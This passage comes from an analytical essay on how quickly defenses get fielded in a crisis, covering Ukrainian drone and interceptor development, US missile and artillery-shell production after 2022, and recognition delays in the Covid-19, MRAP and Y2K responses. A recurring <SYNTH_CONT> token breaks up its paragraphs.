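|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 to 5,000, without most volunteer orders | |
| 2023 | 415,000 to 600,000 | Not meaningful |
| 2024 | 1.7 to 2.2 million | About 4 |
| 2025 | About 4 million, including some robots that don't fly | About 2 |

A fourfold rise in a year is close to the growth of American munitions output in 1942. The rise might have been faster with more money. Ukrainian makers of drones and jammers ran at 37% of capacity in 2024 because the government did not place enough orders, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review.

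### How long a cycle takes

Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organization CNA, concluded in the summer of 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and defenses on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thinks a cycle usually takes a few months and occasionally a few weeks. David Axe reports both estimates in an article for CEPA. Schwennesen and colleagues give an average of six months. The founder of TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, says that Ukrainian companies improve their products every week.

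None of these is a measurement. Bendett and Kirichenko have followed the war closely and are giving their judgment. The six-month average comes from one person, the head of a naval drone company. The founder of TAF Industries was replying to a German arms executive who had compared Ukraine's drone makers to housewives with 3D printers, so he had reason to stress their speed. Some of Molloy's interviewees also speak of weekly changes, but a few dozen interviews cannot establish an average. Nobody seems to have published a proper estimate, which would take a sample of countermeasures and record when each problem appeared, when a fix was first used and when most units had it.

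The estimates also differ because people are timing different things.

| Change | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software or frequency | Operators report a problem | Some drones carry the fix | Days to weeks, by participants' accounts |
| Major change to a long-range drone | Engineers start work | The new version is ready | 4–6 weeks |
| Thermal cameras, to see through fog | Russian vehicles attack in fog, early November 2025 | Russian advances slow, December 2025 | 1–2 months |
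| Fiber-optic drone, a working copy | Beskrestnov documents a Russian one, March 2024 | Ukrainians build their own | 1 week |
| Fiber-optic drone, first deliveries | The same date | Troops receive them, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Interceptor drones in quantity | First success against a fixed-wing drone, February 2024 | Troops receive 1,500 a day, early 2026 | About 2 years |

The switch to thermal cameras was quick because the cameras already existed and technicians could fit them to existing drones. Axe credits the cameras with a drop in Russian gains from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December 2025 to four at the end of the month. Other factors, including heavy Russian losses, may have contributed.

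Fiber-optic drones took over a year to reach Ukrainian troops, even though the idea already existed. One of Molloy's interviewees works for a company that built one in 2022, when a 500-meter spool cost $1,000. According to OSW, Ukraine's forces had a few in 2023 but dropped them in favor of onboard guidance. After Russia showed how useful they were, Ukrainians copied one in a week, but the army still had to decide to buy them and manufacturers had to find enough cable.

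Interceptors followed a similar course. In July 2025 President Zelensky set a goal of 1,000 a day (Zadorozhnyy, *Zelensky sets goal of 1,000 interceptors per day*), and supply passed that level early the next year, about six months after the order. The order had come 17 months after the first success, though some of that time went into building interceptors fast enough to catch a Shahed and learning to guide them by radar.

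Axe puts the American development cycle at three to four years. A six-week modification is at least 26 times as fast, but that ratio compares a change to an existing weapon with a complete programme. The 13 months for fiber-optic drones are a fairer comparison and give a compression ratio of about 3 or 4.

Money and legal authority took time to arrive, even after the invasion had made the threat obvious. Ukraine launched its Army of Drones programme in July 2022 and simplified the rules for buying drones in March 2023, 13 months into the war.

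### Why changes came quickly

Ukrainian engineers could buy most of what they needed from civilian suppliers. The new control software of 2024 ran on hobbyist radios, so a fix could reach thousands of drones without a new factory. Close contact between pilots and technicians also helped. Schwennesen and colleagues describe "fighting technicians" who assemble drones, rewrite their software and pass on what pilots report, often through group chats. A pilot who loses the picture halfway to a target knows within minutes that something is wrong, whereas the vaccine trials of 2020 had to wait months for enough volunteers to fall ill to show whether the vaccines worked.

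In 2023 a small Russian developer, Gagaring, created an encrypted radio protocol much like the one that later helped Ukraine. Its developer says that the military's purchasing officials derided it at first. The army kept using poorly configured civilian radios, which Ukrainian troops learned to exploit. Russia had the engineers and was fighting the same war, so the difference from Ukraine seems to be who could get a new idea accepted. This is only one case, though, and one of the three authors who report it holds a medal from Ukraine's parliament.

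It is less clear how much direct purchasing by army units has contributed. In the summer of 2025 the defense ministry opened DOT-Chain Defence, an online system through which brigades order FPV drones from approved makers. It delivered about 200,000 drones that year, against 2.4 million from the ministry's central purchasing agency, according to Euromaidan Press. Most of the growth in production came before the system existed. Units also bypassed the central agency in other ways, including through volunteers and their own workshops, but nobody has good figures for those. Certification rules introduced in December 2024 slowed purchases, and OSW says they also exposed the process to corruption.

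Ukraine's army also accepts a lot of failure. An estimated 60–80% of FPV strikes do not destroy their target. Ukraine's drone forces fly more than 250 different models, which makes training and repairs harder, and some units had trouble with 3D-printed parts that broke. The army can tolerate these problems because a drone is cheap and carries no crew, so if one fails, the pilot sends another. A vaccine or a change to a power grid's control software has to work far more reliably, because its failure harms the people it is supposed to protect. We should therefore not expect those defenses to arrive as quickly.

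### Groundwork since 2014, much of it Chinese

Ukrainians had eight years of practice before the full-scale invasion. From 2014, when the war in the Donbas region began, soldiers used drones to watch the enemy and correct artillery fire, and by 2015 they were dropping explosives from them. Volunteers did much of the early work. Martins, in *The successes and failures of the Ukrainian drone industry*, counts 50 to 60 companies in the sector by 2021 and about 100 in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Molloy's seven. Molloy may have counted only established manufacturers, while Martins may have included small workshops and suppliers. The number of companies has grown about fivefold since 2022 by Martins's count and seventyfold by Molloy's, which makes the industry look much more like a product of the crisis.

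China's consumer electronics industry was even more important groundwork. It already had factories for small motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers, and Ukraine could order from them at once. If Ukraine had needed to build such factories in 2022, it would have faced the delays that held up American arms makers in 1940 and 1941.

Ukraine's dependence on Chinese drone components has fallen, but estimates of what remains vary. Horowitz and colleagues say that nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war and about 38% did in 2025. According to a December 2025 industry assessment cited by Schwennesen and colleagues, local companies supply about 85% of frames but only 25% of motors, flight controllers and thermal cameras. Molloy reports that Ukraine depends almost entirely on China for magnets and processors. The estimates probably differ partly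 because they define a Chinese component differently. A motor assembled in Ukraine with Chinese magnets could count as Ukrainian in one survey and Chinese in another.

Russia buys from many of the same suppliers. About 90% of the fiber-optic cable on the market comes from China, and one Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company and the Russians both get their spools there. A general shortage would slow both armies, but a Chinese decision to favor Russia could hurt Ukraine badly. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped sending drones. OSW found no sign of this in customs data, perhaps because most of the goods arrive through other countries, especially Poland.

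### When the attacker speeds up too

Suppose a defense takes f months to field and then works for u months before the enemy finds a way around it. If the defenders start on a replacement only at that point, they have protection for a share of the time equal to

u / (f + u)

If a defense takes three months to field and works for two months before the enemy adapts, the defenders have a working defense 40% of the time. That share stays the same if both sides become twice as fast. If only the defenders halve their time, it rises to 57%. But if the enemy also cuts its time from two months to two weeks, the share falls to about 25%, and the defenders are worse off than before even though they work twice as fast.

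There is less evidence about Russia's pace than Ukraine's. Bendett's estimate of two weeks to three months covers both armies. Schwennesen and colleagues think that Russian innovation is markedly slower, but that Russian factories produce a proven design on a far larger scale. If so, Ukraine may often find an answer first and still not have enough of it.

Russia's long-range drone attacks are the best available test, because Ukraine reports how many drones Russia launches and how many Ukraine stops. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, helps publish a regular monitor based on these reports. Ukraine's defense ministry publishes its own monthly interception rates, and Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* collects them for the winter of 2025–26. These rates seem to include missiles, but drones make up nearly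 all of the total.

| Month | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 97–98% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| September 2025 | 87% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| October 2025 | 80% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| November 2025 | 84% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| December 2025 | 80% | Euromaidan Press, from the ministry |
| January 2026 | 83% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | 87% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
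| March 2026 | 90% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 89% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| May 2026 | 92% | Molloy, from the ministry |

Russia's air attacks became more frequent and more effective during 2025. It carried out about 56,700 that year, more than four times as many as in 2024, and nearly all of them with drones. The share of launched drones that got through rose from 2–3% in February to 20% in October.

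The interceptors then reversed this. By February 2026 they accounted for about a third of the drones stopped and more than 70% of the Shaheds shot down over the Kyiv region. Most flights still missed. In one month, about 6,300 flights brought down some 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four flights. (Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reports an effectiveness of over 60%, but it must be measuring something else, perhaps only flights that reached a target.) In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 long-range drones, of which about 1,000 got through, based on that month's interception rate. In March 2026 it launched 6,462, about a quarter more, but only 671 got through, about a third fewer.

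That improvement lasted about six months. Russia launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* by Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), who tracked launches and interceptions for the Ukrainian outlet Texty. They blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. In July the total explosive load of the drones and missiles that got past the defenses more than doubled from June, and Russian attacks killed at least 377 civilians, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports. In August, the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* described a stream of drones over the capital in daylight.

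By October, jet-powered drones made up more than a third of the long-range drones Ukraine shot down, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that in late November Ukraine stopped 77% of the jets and 91% of the other drones, while 255 jets and about 70 others got through. These numbers imply totals of roughly 1,100 jets and 800 other drones, and a combined interception rate of about 83%, back to its January level.

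Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones has not clearly improved since. On September 30, the air force reported shooting down a record 84% of them, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). In early December, the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at about 80% and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation", as Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

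Interception rates are an imperfect measure of protection. They come from one side in the war, and they include decoys, cheap drones that Russia sends to draw fire. Only 3,065 of the drones launched in December 2025 were strike drones, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). If air defense crews recognize a decoy and let it pass, the rate falls although nobody is in more danger. A drone that gets through may also miss its target. But decoys are unlikely to explain the change in the summer of 2026, when damage rose along with the number of jets.

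We also can't tell from the figures what would have happened without the interceptors. More propeller-driven drones would probably have got through, and Russia would have had less need for jets. Ukraine's speed probably saved many lives, even though the overall rate was lower in late 2026 than at the start of 2025. It kept the defenses from falling much further behind, which matters a great deal to the people under attack but is less than one might expect from the production figures.

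The case that speed paid off is stronger at the front. Horowitz and colleagues argue that Ukraine was fielding cheap drones faster than Russia could counter them, and they credit that speed for much of Ukraine's progress in early 2026, including 78 square miles retaken in five days in February. But they wrote before the jet-powered drones arrived in large numbers, and gains on the ground also depend on soldiers, artillery and supplies.

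Russia has had the same trouble defending against Ukraine. Ukrainian long-range drone launches grew from 110 in January 2024 to 7,000 by March 2026. Schwennesen and colleagues cite a British assessment that fewer than a tenth of Ukraine's strike munitions reached their targets. Yet Molloy reports that by mid-2026 such strikes had put at least a third of Russia's oil refining capacity out of action and were reaching Moscow despite more than 100 air defense systems around the city. Ukraine itself aims to stop 95% of incoming weapons, which at the launch rate of March 2026 would still let through about ten drones a night.

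## Missile and shell production after 2022: why some output rose and some did not

The vaccines of 2020, the tanks of 1942 and Ukraine's drones all eventually worked, so looking only at them would overstate what urgency can do. American arms production after February 2022 is a fairer test, because the same government urgently wanted several weapons at the same time and for the same reason, and got different results. The officials who placed the orders and the Congress that paid for them could both see the threat. Two years later, output of one missile had doubled, while the Army was still waiting for the replacements it had ordered for another.

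The Pentagon tried a surge, a temporary rise in output from the existing defense industry. The United States did not convert car plants to make missiles, as it had to make tanks in the 1940s. After a mobilization exercise in 1982, the Pentagon had concluded that a six-month surge would yield "only a negligible increase in production", because some components took too long to arrive, specialized equipment was scarce, and many key parts had a single supplier.

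### Four missiles, one invasion

In September 2024 the Pentagon published a list of weapons whose output had risen and implied that the $5.3 billion it had invested in production was responsible. The Pentagon had no reason to publicize weapons whose output had stagnated, so Loidolt, a researcher at the National Defense University, compared four guided missiles with a wider range of results. The United States had sent all four to Ukraine before 2024, and officials or manufacturers had said they wanted to increase production of each. The Army manages all four, so differences between the military services cannot explain the results.

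| Missile | Purpose | US purchases before the invasion | First replacement orders | Change in output, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | Shoulder-fired, against aircraft | None for 18 years | May 2022 | Replacements not due until mid-2026 |
| Javelin | Shoulder-fired, against tanks | Barely enough, with other buyers, to keep the line open | May 2022 | +14% |
| GMLRS | Guided rocket with a range of about 70 kilometers | Over 26,000 in 2017–2021, including foreign orders | October 2022 | +40% |
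| PAC-3 MSE | Interceptor for the Patriot air defense system | Over 1,000 in 2015–2021 | June 2022 | More than +100% |

The Army's first orders were for the two missiles whose output then grew least. Congress had provided emergency money, and officials could skip competitive bidding and let work begin before settling the price. The Army ordered Stingers within 20 days of receiving the money. Defense News' *US Army signs deal to backfill Stingers sent to Ukraine* (2022) reports a $624.6 million contract for 1,300 missiles, with an estimated completion date of June 30, 2026.

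The Army signed the Stinger contract about three months after Russia's invasion, and the build time was about four years. If it had signed on the day of the invasion, it could have expected the missiles three months sooner.

The Javelin's manufacturer wanted to double production and thought that might take "a couple years". Early in the war, the United States gave away about a third of its Javelin stock, which would have taken roughly five years to replace at the existing production rate. A 14% increase in production shortens that to a little under four and a half years. Funding was available. The Army ordered over 2,000 Javelins in May 2022 and 1,800 more in September, and in 2023 it signed a three-year contract worth up to $7 billion.

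Loidolt says the 40% rise in GMLRS output brought it to 14,000 rockets a month by 2024, but 14,000 is almost certainly a yearly figure. At 14,000 a month, factories would have needed less than two months to make everything the Army and foreign buyers had ordered over the five years before the invasion.

Lockheed Martin had planned much of the increase in PAC-3 MSE production before the invasion, so this apparent best case for urgency is weaker than it looks. The company began enlarging its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022. Before the invasion it intended to reach 500 missiles a year, and it later reached 550, ahead of schedule. If 550 was about twice the 2022 rate, around four-fifths of the increase was already planned. The crisis may still have helped Lockheed carry out the plan, since suppliers had to make more seekers and rocket motors quickly.

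### What a rush order could not buy

The Stinger missile entered service in 1981. By 2022 American stocks were full, and the Army was extending the life of its old missiles while working on a successor. The production line had stopped and restarted seven times to fill foreign orders, and the foreign customer had supplied many of the rare parts. When the Army wanted new missiles, some parts for the seeker, the section in the nose that finds the target, were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign it. According to the defense publication Janes, one of these parts was a sensor with infrared and ultraviolet detectors. The new sensor had to pass a series of tests, and the Army expected it to go into missiles from 2026. Until then, the manufacturer, Raytheon, could use only the remaining old sensors.

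Workers assemble Stingers by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. Raytheon called some of them back. It could offer them money, but it couldn't have taught them the job in 2022 if they hadn't already learned it decades earlier.

Rocket motor supply delayed production of all four missiles. The motors have few civilian customers, so their makers depend on military orders, and the industry had shrunk to a handful of companies. By one estimate, 1,000 smaller firms supply the motors' materials and parts. A study in the 2010s of 35 important American munitions found that 98% of the critical components from lower-level suppliers had only one source. If one of these suppliers falls behind, the missile maker can hire another shift and still lack the parts to build more missiles. Several missile programmes may also depend on the same supplier, so a rush order for one can delay another.

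Earlier purchases had exposed some of these problems while there was time to deal with them. The GMLRS programme had bought a lifetime supply of the chips in its guidance system and, by 2021, had started to set up a second motor supplier. PAC-3's managers kept a schedule of upcoming redesigns and considered the risk of discontinued parts when choosing components. Both programmes still had trouble, and at the end of 2023 the Army was again updating the GMLRS guidance system because parts had gone out of production.

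### Shells

A 155-millimeter artillery shell is a steel body filled with explosive, fired from the gun by a separate propellant charge. It has no seeker or rocket motor, so it should be among the easiest weapons to make quickly, and at first it was. American output doubled in 2023 to more than 28,000 a month, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, and the Army expected to reach 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024. The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed* gives the official targets.

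| Date | Monthly target | Reported monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | | 14,000–14,500 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | About 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | About 40,000 |
| March 2026 | 100,000, due since October 2025 | 36,000 |

In June 2025 the Army's armaments chief still thought the Army would miss the final target by only a few months (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025). A month later, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that output had been stuck at 40,000 for nearly a year.

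The figure for March 2026 comes from the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the inspector general, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). A month earlier, the Army's head of acquisition put output at 56,000, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The two may have been counting different things. The inspector general's plant-by-plant figures for shell bodies, the scarcest part, add up to a third total.

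| Plant making shell bodies | Monthly goal | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Sum | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The two Pennsylvania plants made exactly 36,000, so the lower total may leave out the Canadian plant. By any of these counts, the Army was far short of its goal five months after the deadline.

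The Army took a risk on the Mesquite plant to save time. In late 2022 it hired General Dynamics to build the plant and accepted machinery that was designed for an older shell but already available. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reports that nobody had shown the machinery could meet American specifications for the newer shell. Officials knew the risk was high. The company began missing deadlines within seven months. The plant opened in 2024 at a cost of $469 million, and by March 2026 it had not made a single usable shell body. At-risk vaccine production in 2020 was a similar gamble, but the government had backed several vaccines in case one failed. For shells, it was counting on this one plant for 30% of its goal and had not let other companies compete for the contract.

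Other parts of the supply chain also matter, because

finished rounds = the smallest of (shell bodies, filling capacity, propelling charges)

The Army hopes to have the capacity to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, using a modernized plant in Iowa and new ones in Kansas and Arkansas. Most of that capacity will go unused if the Army still has only 46,000 shell bodies a month to fill. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in October that propelling charges were also limiting production, because the United States imports the high-grade nitrocellulose they need. The Army had restarted production of at least one older type of ammunition to get around such delays.

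Under the Army's latest proposal, Mesquite would make 20,000 shell bodies a month, and other suppliers would make 9,000 more by December 2028. With the 71,000 planned for the other three plants, the total would be 100,000. If everything works, the Army will meet its goal more than three years late and nearly seven years after the invasion. The inspector general was unconvinced because the Army hadn't explained how Mesquite, which had no output, would reach 20,000.

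It is also unclear whether 100,000 was the right number. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, finds that the Army did not base the increase on the Pentagon's total need for shells. The Pentagon has no overall plan linking production to what it needs, and officials told GAO that without one they tend to react to events. Even when a visible threat gets a factory built quickly, the government can still end up with too much of one weapon and too little of another.

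### Did the earlier purchases cause the surge?

Loidolt attributes the differences among the four missiles to purchases and investment made before the crisis, not to the government's efforts afterward. The claim that earlier spending contributed to the differences is more convincing than the claim that later efforts did not.

Four cases are too few to rule out chance. If earlier purchases made no difference and the missiles were ranked at random, the two with idle or nearly idle production lines would still rank last one time in six. Loidolt also did not choose the missiles at random, and acknowledges that they are not perfectly comparable.

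A simpler explanation, the missile's age, fits the ranking equally well. Stinger entered service in 1981, Javelin in 1996, GMLRS in 2005 and PAC-3 MSE in 2015, and the newer the missile, the more its output grew. Newer weapons have fewer discontinued parts and more people who remember how to build them. Age and neglect are hard to separate, since armies tend to stop buying old weapons. Output of the artillery shell, a design from the middle of the last century, nearly tripled, which suggests that age alone is not the problem, although the shell has no electronics that could go out of production.

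It is also uncertain whether the earlier purchases caused the later increase. The Army may have bought PAC-3s, and Lockheed may have enlarged its plant, because both expected demand to grow anyway, in which case the purchases and the increase would share a cause. The best evidence for Loidolt's view therefore comes from the histories of individual programmes. Stinger's makers had to redesign the seeker because its suppliers had disappeared after years without orders, while GMLRS managers knew which parts were about to run out because they were still buying rockets.

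Loidolt's comparison stops in 2024, which weakens the claim that crisis spending achieved little. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for advanced missiles like the PAC-3. A missile ordered in June 2022 would therefore have arrived between July 2024 and September 2026, so the comparison could hardly have found much effect from new orders. Loidolt allows that the spending may produce results later. Shell production also suggests that crisis spending helped. The inspector general attributes part of the increase in shells to the expansion and modernization of existing plants, much of which the Army paid for during the crisis.

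For a government that needs a defense within two years, though, crisis spending that takes three years to work is little better than spending that fails, because only what the government bought earlier will arrive in time.

### Two years of interceptors in 39 days

By August 2026, according to CSIS, the United States could make about 600 PAC-3 MSEs a year, only slightly more than the 550 it had reached earlier. JINSA (2026), an American think tank that campaigns for larger munitions stocks, estimates that American forces used about 1,200 PAC-3 interceptors in 39 days of the war with Iran. That is two years of production at the new rate, even though production had doubled after 2022.

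The shortage also affected countries that were not fighting Iran. Al-Monitor's *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reports that the war drained stocks in the United States and the Gulf while Ukraine was urgently asking for interceptors, and that some European countries were holding on to their own in case they needed them.

After more than three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, the Pentagon requested 341 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in its 2026 budget, then 3,203 in its 2027 budget. The jump suggests that a government buys more readily for its own war than for someone else's, though some planning for larger orders may have predated the war with Iran. In August, Congress had still not approved most of the money, and 92% of the interceptors depended on a spending bill that might not pass. Lockheed has a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to raise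 production, and the Pentagon expects capacity to reach 2,000 a year by 2030. At that rate, replacing 1,200 interceptors would take about seven months.

### Cheap drones reach the Gulf

Russia had been attacking Ukrainian cities with Iranian-designed Shahed drones since the autumn of 2022. Any government within range of Iran could see the damage and, from 2024, how Ukraine was learning to shoot the drones down cheaply. If a threat in one country speeds up defenses in others, the Gulf states should have been well prepared by 2026.

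American officers had studied Ukrainian defenses against Shahed drones and used them in Europe, but could not get similar ones adopted in the Middle East. An Iranian drone then killed six American troops in Kuwait. This account comes second-hand from UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon Reportedly Ignored Calls to Use Ukrainian Interceptors*. The outlet belongs to the Ukrainian government, which wants to sell such defenses abroad. If the account is accurate, the officers who had worked on the threat saw it, but the commanders who could have ordered a response did not.

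The United States moved quickly once its own forces were under attack. In April 2026 the Army secretary told Congress that the service had bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones, at less than $10,000 each, to use against Iran's Shaheds. An American-owned company had already tested the drones in Ukraine, so the Army did not have to wait for a new design or find out in combat whether it worked. Pentagon planners hope for similar speed with other cheap weapons. Under a May 2026 agreement, one company expects to deliver its first 1,000 low-cost cruise missiles in 2027, whereas a Tomahawk cruise missile takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. The schedule for the cheap missiles is still a forecast, as the one for Mesquite was.

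The United Arab Emirates came under much heavier attack. Iran aimed nearly 3,000 missiles and drones at the country in six months, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026). That is about 500 a month, less than a tenth of the number of long-range drones Russia launched at Ukraine in March 2026. The Emirates also had money and their own large arms company. By late April they had secured exclusive Gulf rights to interceptors from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, ahead of Saudi Arabia and Qatar. But Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reports that the first deliveries ran into a critical shortage of operators, and that technicians had not finished connecting the interceptors to the country's other defenses.

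Ukraine's experience therefore saved other countries much of the time needed to build defenses, but far less of the time needed to recognize the threat or train people to use them. The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* reports that cooperation has grown since. What the Gulf states learn from this cooperation will quickly become outdated if Iran starts using jet-powered drones, as Russia has.

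## From first warnings to a decision to act

Gulf governments could have ordered interceptor drones well before Iran attacked their countries. Histories of successful crisis programmes tend to measure time from the order, which hides this kind of delay. Three cases are dated well enough to measure it: the American response to Covid-19 in early 2020, the Pentagon's response to roadside bombs in Iraq, and the repair of computers before 2000.

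### Tests and masks in early 2020

On December 31, 2019, health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. The American health secretary declared a public health emergency on January 31. On February 25, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned that the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life. The next day, President Trump said the risk to Americans was very low. He declared a national emergency on March 13. The recognition lag was therefore one month for the health department and over ten weeks for the White House.

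Scientists at the CDC began work on a test within days of seeing the virus's genome, before an emergency was declared, and the FDA authorized it on February 4. But one of the kit's three components gave false results in many state laboratories, and three weeks passed before the CDC told them to leave it out. Hospitals and universities could have filled the gap with their own tests, but the emergency declaration had made this harder because the FDA now expected them to get its authorization first. It relaxed that rule only on February 29. The country reached 100,000 tests a day in late March. By then, infections in some cities had been doubling about every three days. At that rate, a three-week delay allows seven doublings, a 128-fold increase.

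South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on January 20, 2020, within a day of the United States. Its officials asked test makers to start work a week later and approved the first commercial kit on February 4. By the second week of March, South Korea had tested more than 200,000 people, while the United States had probably tested no more than a tenth as many. South Korea had not had enough tests in 2015, when an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people. It then changed its law so regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency.

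The delay with masks had more to do with money. The US stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, the masks that filter out most airborne particles. The health department thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year, so the stockpile would have lasted a little over a day. The government had handed out most of its respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. On January 22 the co-owner of a Texas factory offered to restart idle production lines that could make about 1.7 million N95 masks a week. He had expanded in 2009 and almost gone bankrupt when orders stopped, so he wanted a firm commitment this time. The department did not accept the offer.

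The government announced an order for hundreds of millions of N95 masks on March 21, seven weeks after declaring the health emergency. 3M, the largest American producer, was already working at full capacity, making about 35 million a month, and expected to reach 50 million in June. In May, many hospitals were still disinfecting and reusing single-use masks.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq

The Pentagon had known about the danger of mines for decades. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), mines caused 70% of American vehicle losses in Vietnam and 60% in Somalia. An Army report after Somalia called the Humvee, the standard light truck, a "death trap" if it set off an antitank mine, even with a protective kit. Rhodesia and South Africa had already developed trucks with a V-shaped hull that deflects a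 blast to the sides. These trucks cut mine injuries by 60–70% and nearly eliminated deaths. The United States had bought only a few of them when it invaded Iraq in March 2003.

The defense researcher Christopher Lamb told Congress that field commanders began asking for these trucks in June 2003, according to the newspaper column *Protecting U.S. troops means being able to master nimble, effective procurement*. Senior officers soon accepted that the bombs were a serious threat. In January 2004, the council that approves Marine Corps equipment voted to put armor on every vehicle in the operation, so the recognition lag was about seven months. But the armor went onto flat-bottomed trucks, which remained vulnerable to bombs underneath.

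On February 17, 2005, a Marine commander in Iraq sent an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs. The Marine Corps' purchasing office had already seen a draft and identified nine possible suppliers. In June the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armored model. Staff handling the MRAP request apparently took this as the answer and stopped work on it in August, although he later told auditors he had not intended them to stop. At their last briefing, they told the council that approves requirements that the purchasing office was developing a solution, but that office was waiting for the council's approval of a requirement. In November 2006 an information technology specialist closed the request in the tracking system.

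Marine officials later said that no company could have supplied such a fleet quickly, the Arizona Daily Star reports. There was a case for buying armored Humvees first, because they were already in production and most attacks in 2005 came from the side. The officer who signed the request later said he had expected the new trucks within two to five years, though the request called the need immediate. But none of this explains why nobody placed a smaller order. In 2004 the Marines had received mine-resistant engineering trucks six months after approving the need for 27 of them.

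Cost probably played a part. An armored Humvee cost about $230,000. Congress eventually provided over $22 billion for some 15,000 MRAPs, or roughly $1.5 million each. Pentagon leaders also expected a short war, according to a 2007 speech in the Congressional Record. An official who thinks the fighting will end within a year has little reason to buy an expensive truck that takes a year to arrive. American aircraft makers had hesitated to expand in 1940 for much the same reason.

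In the summer of 2006 insurgents responded to the better-armored Humvees by planting more bombs under the road. Commanders in Iraq sent new requests that May and July, this time to the Joint Staff, which serves all the armed forces. The Pentagon started an MRAP programme in February 2007, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (2009). Robert Gates, who had become defense secretary two months earlier, made it the top purchasing priority in May 2007. Defense News (2016) reports that he had learned of the vehicles by reading about them and was surprised to find that several earlier attempts to buy them had stalled.

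The Pentagon then moved fast. According to DefenceTalk, it used proven technology, set minimal requirements, ordered from nine companies, and tested the trucks while factories were making them. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) found that troops had about 6,600 of them by July 2008. Marines in an MRAP were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured than Marines in an armored Humvee.

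Getting from the first requests to those 6,600 trucks took 61 months, and 44 of them passed before the programme began. Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform*, therefore blame the process for deciding what the military needs, not the purchasing system. An audit of 29 urgent Marine requests, described by the watchdog group POGO, found that identifying and approving a solution took about six months on average, which the auditors considered too slow. If the request of February 2005 had moved at that pace and led to a full programme, the programme would have started 18 months sooner.

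### A deadline nobody could move

Programmers in the 1960s saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. Robert Bemer, a computer scientist, warned about this in print in 1971. In 1989, one of the Social Security Administration's programs could not handle dates after 1999, and the agency began repairs on its own. Congress held its first hearing in April 1996. In February 1997 the White House budget office published a repair schedule for the whole government, and by the end of March 1999 agencies reported that 92% of their most important systems were ready.

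The recognition lag was seven years from the discovery at Social Security, or 25 from Bemer's article. Most of that delay did little damage because few programs would fail before the date arrived. Anyone could also easily check the danger by setting a test computer's clock forward, so a manager who saw the payroll program crash did not need to trust an expert's forecast.

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The Pentagon temporarily lost the ability to process some satellite images, and a laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. It is hard to say how much harm the repairs prevented. Americans spent about $100 billion on them. Italy and Russia did much less and also had few serious failures. Those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that American suppliers had already fixed, but some of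 the American money was probably still wasted.

| Case | Recognition lag | Decision lag | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 tests | Under 2 weeks, at the CDC | Almost none | About 7 weeks to a widely usable test |
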